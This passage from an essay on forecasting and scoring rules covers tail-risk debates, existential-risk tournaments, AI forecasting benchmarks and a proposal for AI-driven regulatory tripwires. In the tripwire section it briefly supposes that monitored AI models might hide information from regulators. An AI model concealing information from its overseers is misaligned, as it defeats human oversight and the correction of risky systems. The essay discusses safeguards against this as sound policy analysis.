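In both studies, the models' upper quantiles were usually too low. In FreeCiv, outcomes 150 turns ahead exceeded the 75% quantile 55.8% of the time, when they should have exceeded it at most 25% of the time. For the historical measles seasons, the figure was 82.3% at twenty weeks, and all 28 models set the quantile too low. A hospital that planned for the 75% quantile would therefore run short far more often than it expected, even though the worst CRPS penalties come from forecasts that are much too high.

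### Training with five proper scores

Developers also use proper scores to train models, and the choice of score affects what a model learns. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B five times on the same 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events, each time with a different strictly proper score as the reward. They used the logarithmic, Brier and spherical scores and two scores from the beta family. The spherical score divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(p² + (1 − p)²), where p is the forecast probability of "yes". Beta(2,8) puts most of its weight on low action thresholds, and Beta(8,8) puts most of its weight on thresholds near one half.

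For each question, the model wrote eight answers, and training made those with better-than-average scores more likely. The researchers then tested each version on 965 new questions. The table shows the logarithmic score as a penalty. The last column ranks each trained version among the five on the score used to train it.

| Training score | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Calibration error | Rank on its own score |
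|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 0.1653 | 0.5132 | 0.043 | 1 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.5185 | 0.057 | 1 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.5273 | 0.054 | 3 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.1677 | 0.5223 | 0.045 | 3 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.1731 | 0.5536 | 0.095 | 5 |
| None (original model) | 0.1861 | 0.5585 | 0.110 | – |

Training on a score did not guarantee the best result on that score. The version trained with Beta(8,8) came last of the five even on Beta(8,8). But most of the differences are small, and each row comes from one training run. When Turtel and colleagues repeated the logarithmic and Brier versions three times each, the logarithmic version averaged slightly better on both scores.

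Splitting the errors into bias (forecasts that are too high or too low overall), information (how well the forecasts follow the outcomes) and noise (variation unrelated to the outcomes) showed a clearer difference. Across the three runs, the Brier version had more information, and the logarithmic version had less bias and less noise. Less noise mainly helps someone who acts on a single forecast, because averaging several can remove much of the noise anyway.

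These results are consistent with all five scores rewarding honesty. The scores share the same best forecast, but a model trained for only 200 steps can correct different mistakes first depending on which score is used to train it.

During training, the scores can differ greatly in how strongly they separate forecasts of rare events. Suppose two of the eight answers give probabilities of 2% and 10% for an event that doesn't happen. Under both the logarithmic and Brier rewards, their scores differ by about 1% of the largest possible penalty. Under Beta(8,8), they differ by less than 0.001%, so training would hardly favour the lower forecast. The experiment can't show how much this matters for extreme risks, because its test events weren't rare (28.5% of them happened).

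## Forecasts of catastrophe and the choice of when to sound an alarm

The best-known tournaments for human forecasters have also avoided rare events. In the early 2010s, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, sponsored contests on questions such as whether the Syrian government would fall in 2013. The question writers chose events they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening. A team led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock won by finding and training unusually accurate people, whom it called superforecasters.

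In 2022, an article by Nassim Taleb, a former derivatives trader, with Bar-Yam and Cirillo described the use of forecasting tournaments to assess extreme risks as a "masquerade". Tetlock's side replied the same year, and Taleb's side answered in 2023. Taleb argues that even a good estimate of the probability of a catastrophe is a poor guide to how much harm to expect. Tetlock argues that better probabilities are still useful, and that deciding when to act on them is a separate task.

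### Probability and expected harm

Taleb (2020), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, describes a trader who thinks the market will probably rise but has bet on a fall. This can make sense if, for example, the market has an 80% chance of rising 1% and a 20% chance of falling 10%, because the average change is then a fall of 1.2%. A record of right and wrong calls on the market's direction would not show whether the trader made money.

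The same applies to deaths in a war or pandemic. Let P(x) be the probability that deaths exceed x. Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, write the expected deaths from events above a threshold K as

G = K P(K) + ∫ P(x) dx, taken from x = K upwards.

Multiplying the probability by the size of the smallest event that counts gives only K P(K). The integral adds the harm beyond K. It is small for thin-tailed distributions. For a normal distribution with mean zero and K at three standard deviations, G is only 1.09 times K P(K). But many kinds of disaster have tails closer to a Pareto curve, where P(x) = P(K)(K/x)^a. The integral is then K P(K)/(a − 1), so

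G = K P(K) × a/(a − 1).

Here a is the reciprocal of the tail index ξ from the rainfall example, so a smaller a means a heavier tail. In the last column of the table, K is 1 million deaths and any toll above 8 billion counts as 8 billion.

| a | G as a multiple of K P(K), no upper limit | G as a multiple of K P(K), limit of 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1.1 | 11 | 6.9 |
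| 1 | Infinite | 10 |
| 0.5 | Infinite | 178 |

Taleb and colleagues estimate that the tail exponent, a, is well below 1 for both pandemics and wars, which would imply an infinite expected death toll. Real death tolls have a limit, but even with that limit and a at 0.5, multiplying the probability of at least 1 million deaths by 1 million would understate the expected deaths by a factor of 178. A small change in a would change that factor greatly.

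Probability and expected harm can move in opposite directions. A 2% chance of more than 1 million deaths with a = 3 gives 30,000 expected deaths. A 1% chance with a = 1.1 and no upper limit gives 110,000. A forecaster who correctly reported the fall from 2% to 1% might still leave people thinking that the danger had halved.

Errors in probability can also grow when they are converted into a level of harm. Suppose a planner asks for the death toll that has a 1% chance of being exceeded, and all the forecaster's probabilities are ten times too low. The estimated toll is 2.2 times too low if a is 3, and 100 times too low if a is 0.5. Taleb and colleagues prove that although a probability can never be off by more than 1, uncertainty about it can make the average of K infinite.

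They go too far in concluding that skill at predicting P(K) provides no information about G. G is P(K) multiplied by the average toll of the events above K, so if the shape of the tail stays the same, a tenfold rise in the probability means a tenfold rise in expected harm. The probability is uninformative only if the tail changes with it in some unknown way. Bank supervisors use both quantities, in the form of value at risk and expected shortfall.

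Taleb would rather estimate the whole tail with extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. This approach uses the sizes of past disasters as well as their number, which helps when there are few of them. But it depends heavily on the tail parameter a, the number that matters most to Taleb, and Brehmer and Strokorb's theorem means that no proper score can reliably confirm its value, in a forecasting tournament or anywhere else.

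### Accuracy and the alarm

In *False Dichotomy Alert*, Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022) reply that superforecasting was meant to improve intelligence analysts' answers to questions that would soon be resolved, not to estimate tails. On more than 400 such questions, its Brier scores were 25% to 70% lower than those of competitors and comparison groups. They propose that analysts make the forecasts as accurate as possible and that policymakers decide how many false alarms to accept. They illustrate this division of labour with hypothetical figures based loosely on tournament results.

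| Real threats caught | False alarm rate, better forecasters | False alarm rate, other forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

The policymaker chooses the row, and better forecasting lowers the false alarm rate in each one. If one candidate threat in a hundred is real, a policymaker who wants to catch 84% of the real ones will get 59 false alarms for each one caught with the better forecasters, and 79 with the others. Someone as cautious as Taleb might choose the last row, where the better forecasters hardly help because the policymaker responds to nearly everything.

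Tetlock and colleagues' best argument is that precaution also requires probabilities. Taleb and colleagues accept that some warnings are frivolous and would reserve extreme precaution for systemic risks from processes that multiply, as infections do. But someone must still decide which claims about such risks are plausible enough to act on, or anyone who can describe a worst case could block genetically modified crops or the Large Hadron Collider. Taleb and colleagues answer that understanding which processes produce heavy tails is different from forecasting. This understanding helps identify the dangerous categories, but it doesn't tell a government how to divide a budget between two threats in the same category.

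Each side also asks whether better probabilities would change any decision. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent US president would have done in 2019 if the estimated probability of a pandemic in 2020 had risen from 1% to 10%. Taleb and colleagues ask what difference it makes to refine the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15% to 17%. In the cost-loss model, a change in probability matters to users whose action thresholds lie between the old value and the new one. Many precautions against a pandemic cost little compared with the losses a pandemic would cause, so their thresholds could easily be between 1% and 10%, whereas far fewer decisions have a threshold between 15% and 17%.

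Under this model, the division of labour also has a weakness. Tetlock and colleagues treat the alarm threshold as a value judgment, but the threshold is C/L, and L depends on how severe the event would be. Suppose a government will fund a programme only if it prevents at least 50,000 deaths on average, and the programme would prevent every death in any pandemic that would otherwise kill more than 1 million. If a is 3, such a pandemic kills 1.5 million on average and the action threshold is 3.3%. If a is 1.1, it kills 11 million on average and the threshold is 0.45%. At a forecast of 1%, the government should fund the programme if a is 1.1 but not if a is 3, even though its values are the same. Policymakers therefore also need a forecast of severity, which a yes-or-no question doesn't provide.

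The two sides disagree less on this point than their tone suggests. Tetlock and colleagues agree that tail risks call for full predictive distributions and for scores suited to the decision-maker, such as the logarithmic score. They also mention Ferro and Stephenson's indices for rare events. They concede that the benefit of their training methods may fall toward zero as events become rarer, and that nobody has tested the methods on tail risks. They add that neither side knows how rare an event must be before the benefit disappears.

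### How many questions it takes

Finding out would take a great deal of data. Suppose that events of a certain kind have a true probability of 1%, and compare a forecaster who always says 1% with one who always says 0.1%. Under the Brier score, the correct forecaster does 0.000099 worse on each question where nothing happens and 0.0179 better on each question where the event occurs. The average advantage is 0.000081 per question, with a standard deviation of 0.00179. For the average to stand two standard errors above zero, the number of independent questions must be

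n = (2 × 0.00179/0.000081)² ≈ 1,950.

With the logarithmic score, the average advantage is 0.01407 and the standard deviation is 0.230, so about 1,070 questions are enough. The next table repeats the calculation for other cases.

| True probability | Wrong forecast | Questions needed, Brier score | Questions needed, logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 1,950 | 1,070 |
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 19,700 | 10,800 |
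| 1% | 10% | 20 | 45 |

If one forecaster always gives a probability of 1% and another always gives 0.1%, which of them scores better depends only on how often the event happens. The 1% forecaster gets the better Brier score if it happens on more than 0.55% of questions, and the better logarithmic score if it happens on more than 0.39%. If the true rate is 1%, the 0.1% forecaster would still be ahead after 1,000 questions 6.6% of the time on the Brier score and 1.0% of the time on the logarithmic score.

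A global catastrophe with a 1% annual probability provides one forecasting question a year, so judging forecasts of it would take about a thousand years, even with the logarithmic score. Asking more questions at once helps only if they are independent, and fifty questions about the consequences of one war provide closer to one question's worth of evidence than fifty.

As the last row of the table shows, exaggerating a 1% risk tenfold becomes noticeable after a few dozen questions, while understating it tenfold can go unnoticed for a thousand or more. An organisation that picks its forecasters by their record over a quiet period will therefore tend to keep the ones who understate rare risks. Taleb and colleagues make a similar point about hedge funds, where those with the best records turned out to be the most vulnerable in 2008.

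### A proper score for rare catastrophes

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) recommends the logarithmic score for forecasts of catastrophe because it is more sensitive to small probabilities. It also suggests breaking a tiny probability into a chain of larger ones. A forecaster might reach 0.1% through three steps of 10% each, and ordinary questions can test whether someone is good at 10% forecasts. But the errors multiply, so if each of the three estimates is twice what it should be, the final probability is eight times what it should be.

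Another of their suggestions would partly answer Taleb's objection. Instead of giving a probability for a death toll the researcher chose, forecasters would name the tolls they think have a 50%, 1% and 0.1% chance of being exceeded, which would describe part of the tail.

Karger and colleagues oppose calls for scores that penalise understating existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster) more than exaggerating it. They want proper scores to act as a "firewall" between accuracy and advocacy, with policymakers weighing the unequal harms of misses and false alarms afterwards. They argue that if officials ignore any risk below 1%, researchers should educate the officials and leave the forecasts unchanged.

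Tetlock and colleagues are right that an improper score would damage trust in the forecasts. But they consider only a neutral proper score and a skewed improper one, and Schervish's theorem shows that a proper score can also be skewed. Even the Brier score, which they call value-neutral, involves a choice to weight all action thresholds equally. A score that puts most of its weight on thresholds below 5% treats misses as much worse than false alarms, and honest reporting is still the best strategy. The logarithmic score gives low thresholds more weight than the Brier score does, but on average it still penalises a tenfold exaggeration of a 1% risk about five times as much as a tenfold understatement.

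### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the largest attempt to apply tournament methods to catastrophes, ran from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. The participants were 169 superforecasters and specialists in fields such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. The tournament had 172 questions, some about the next few years and others about human extinction by 2100.

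The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 questions that have resolved so far. Superforecasters and specialists were about equally accurate overall. The most and least accurate groups of participants differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could easily be chance. Members of the public did much worse. Individual participants failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to questions about unlikely events that did not happen. Forecasters who understate risk also look good on such questions.

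AI progress was the main surprise. The table gives the probabilities each group assigned to the actual results on three AI benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
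| QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected too much progress on climate technology, but the superforecasters were closer. Their median forecast for the 2024 price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram and the specialists' was $3.50, while the actual price was $7.50. In both fields the superforecasters expected less change than the specialists did, which made their forecasts less accurate on AI and more accurate on hydrogen. The four AI results also have a common cause, so they provide much less evidence than four independent questions would. Later evidence is consistent with these results, however. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the general public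 had underestimated it most.

The correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved short-run questions and their estimates of catastrophe by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The organisers had hoped to use short-run accuracy to judge whose long-run forecasts to believe, but these results gave them no basis for doing so. The results are only weak evidence that no relationship exists, because with 38 questions and participants of similar ability, much of the difference in scores is luck, which would hide a moderate correlation. More questions resolve in 2030, but those too will mostly test forecasts of ordinary events.

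In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that four months of debate, with incentives for sharing good arguments, barely changed either side's forecasts. The people most worried about AI gave especially extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, so early results could do little to show whether they were right.

In a follow-up, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people in two groups, one that put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and one that put it at 0.12%. The groups looked for questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would most change their minds. Until those questions resolve, any policy with an action threshold between those two estimates looks justified to the first group and wasteful to the second.

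### Scoring forecasters against one another

When the outcome is decades away, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose using intersubjective measures, which score forecasters on how well they predict one another. In their main version, Reciprocal Scoring, the organisers randomly divide highly accurate forecasters into separate teams, and each team predicts the other's median forecast. The result is available within days, even for a question about 2100. The teams can't communicate, so in theory each does best by working out the most reasonable answer and expecting the other team to do the same.

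Reciprocal scoring can also be applied to judgments that have no outcome, such as which of several policies would reduce a risk most. The proposal calls objective outcomes the "gold standard" and reciprocal scores the "silver standard". It recommends pairing each long-run question with a reciprocal one, and trusting the reciprocal scores only as far as they predict objective accuracy on questions that do resolve.

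That check can't reveal an error that all the forecasters share. Superforecasters gave a median probability of 2.3% that AI would win Olympiad gold by the date it did. A team that had predicted this median exactly would have earned a perfect reciprocal score for a forecast that scored badly against the outcome. Forecasters are most likely to share errors where they get the least feedback, and those are also the cases where the method is most needed.

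The Forecasting Research Institute reports that tournament participants who were better at predicting other people's views gave lower estimates of existential risk in every category. They may have been better judges of risk, or the result may reflect people's tendency to assume that others think as they do. Someone with an unusual view who makes this assumption will score badly on this measure whether or not the view is correct. The strongest believers in AI risk did overestimate how worried everyone else was.

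### Catastrophe forecasts from AI models

AI models can now answer such questions every week. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), described in its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026). AIRO takes the median forecast of four leading models, which at launch were GPT-6 Astra, Fable 5.1, Opus 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro. Each model runs its own web searches and gives a short rationale with its main sources, according to the institute's project page, *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026).

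A catastrophe here means an event that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The table compares AIRO's first published forecasts with human experts' answers to similar questions in the survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

| Period | AI-caused catastrophe, AIRO | AI-caused catastrophe, experts | Any catastrophe, AIRO | Any catastrophe, experts |
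|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 12 months | 0.01% | – | 0.04% | – |
| By 2030 | 0.47% | 0.3% | 1.1% | – |
| By 2050 | 6% | 2% | 8.5% | 4.2% |
| By 2100 | 12.3% | 5% | 19% | 10% |

The four models' estimates of the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. Taking the median reduces the effect of one odd answer, but it can't remove a mistake that all four models make. The models search the web and may find published expert estimates, so agreement with the experts would not be independent confirmation.

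AIRO partly meets Taleb's demand for more than one probability. Its questions about harm from AI incidents cover several levels of severity, such as 100,000 deaths or $220 billion in damage, so the answers give several points on the curve P(x). The probability of crossing the catastrophe threshold leaves out how severe the event would be, but this matters less than it does for smaller events. K is already about 800 million deaths, so the average toll above it can't be more than about ten times K. The harm of extinction would be much higher if it included the loss of future generations.

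The case for trusting these forecasts rests mainly on ForecastBench, the institute's benchmark. In July 2026, an AI model reached parity with superforecasters on it, meaning that the two were statistically indistinguishable (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). The result was similar in a separate contest, where ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by an average of 0.26 points per question, a difference far too small to be significant (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). AI models are clearly good at ordinary forecasting questions.

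These results provide little evidence about probabilities below 1%. According to Epoch AI, ForecastBench takes its questions from prediction markets and from databases on subjects such as economic statistics and armed conflicts, and grades forecasts with a difficulty-adjusted Brier score. *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) reports a difference of 0.015 between two older models on the benchmark, about 185 times the average Brier penalty for saying 0.1% when the truth is 1%. A model could therefore understate every small risk tenfold and keep its place in the ranking. In the simulated games, models tended to overestimate the probability of rare events, though the selection of questions may explain part of that.

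Parity also may not extend to the subjects that AIRO covers. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) notes that human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress. For example, a forecast from the summer of 2026 gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems (a set of famous open questions in mathematics) that year. A single miss is weak evidence, since events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty, but this one fits the pattern from the tournament and from Todd's review.

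Alexander also reports that when the institute tested conditional forecasts about a year earlier, AI models did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. AIRO publishes conditional forecasts too, and its models' forecast of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2030 was 1.42 times as high under the assumption of faster AI progress over the next six months. Newer models may do better on such questions, and the institute is preparing a benchmark to test this.

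Waiting for the outcome would do little to show whether the experts' forecast of 2% or AIRO's forecast of 6% was better. If no AI-caused catastrophe happens by 2050, that will favour the experts' forecast by a likelihood ratio of only 0.98 to 0.94.

### Forecasts as a tripwire

Abaluck would use forecasts like these to trigger an alarm. AI models working for a regulator would read the leading AI companies' code, training runs and research notes, then forecast specific dangers, such as the chance that the release of a new model contributes to a biological incident with at least 1 million deaths by a certain date. If the probability rose above a set level, the regulator would pause development until the forecast had fallen and stayed down for a fixed period. The aim is to act before anyone has demonstrated a dangerous capability, which existing proposals often require first.

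Abaluck recognises that catastrophes are too rare to validate the forecasts and would test the models on more frequent events, such as release dates, benchmark results and security incidents short of disaster. These tests could show whether inside information improves the forecasts. Relying on the models for catastrophes would still require assuming that a model that is good at forecasting security incidents with a 20% probability is also good at forecasting catastrophes with a 0.2% probability. The companies, or the AI models being monitored, might also hide information, so the proposal includes audits and heavy penalties for concealment.

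The proposal doesn't set a level for the tripwire. Abaluck says only that a 10% risk of extinction within a year would clearly require immediate action. Setting the threshold at 10% would imply that a pause is a tenth as bad as human extinction, if the pause removes the risk. Hardly anyone would consider a pause that bad, so the threshold should presumably be much lower. But a lower threshold relies more on small probabilities that nobody can check against a record.

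A tripwire would also reduce the evidence about its own accuracy. The forecasts are conditional on a release going ahead, so if a high forecast leads the regulator to stop the release, there is no outcome to score. A catastrophe after a low forecast would reveal a miss, but after a stopped release nobody could tell whether the alarm was false or had averted a disaster. Simulated games don't have this problem, because researchers can replay from the same saved position with and without the intervention. Alexander reports that the institute is already using them in this way to test whether AI models can forecast the effects of an action.
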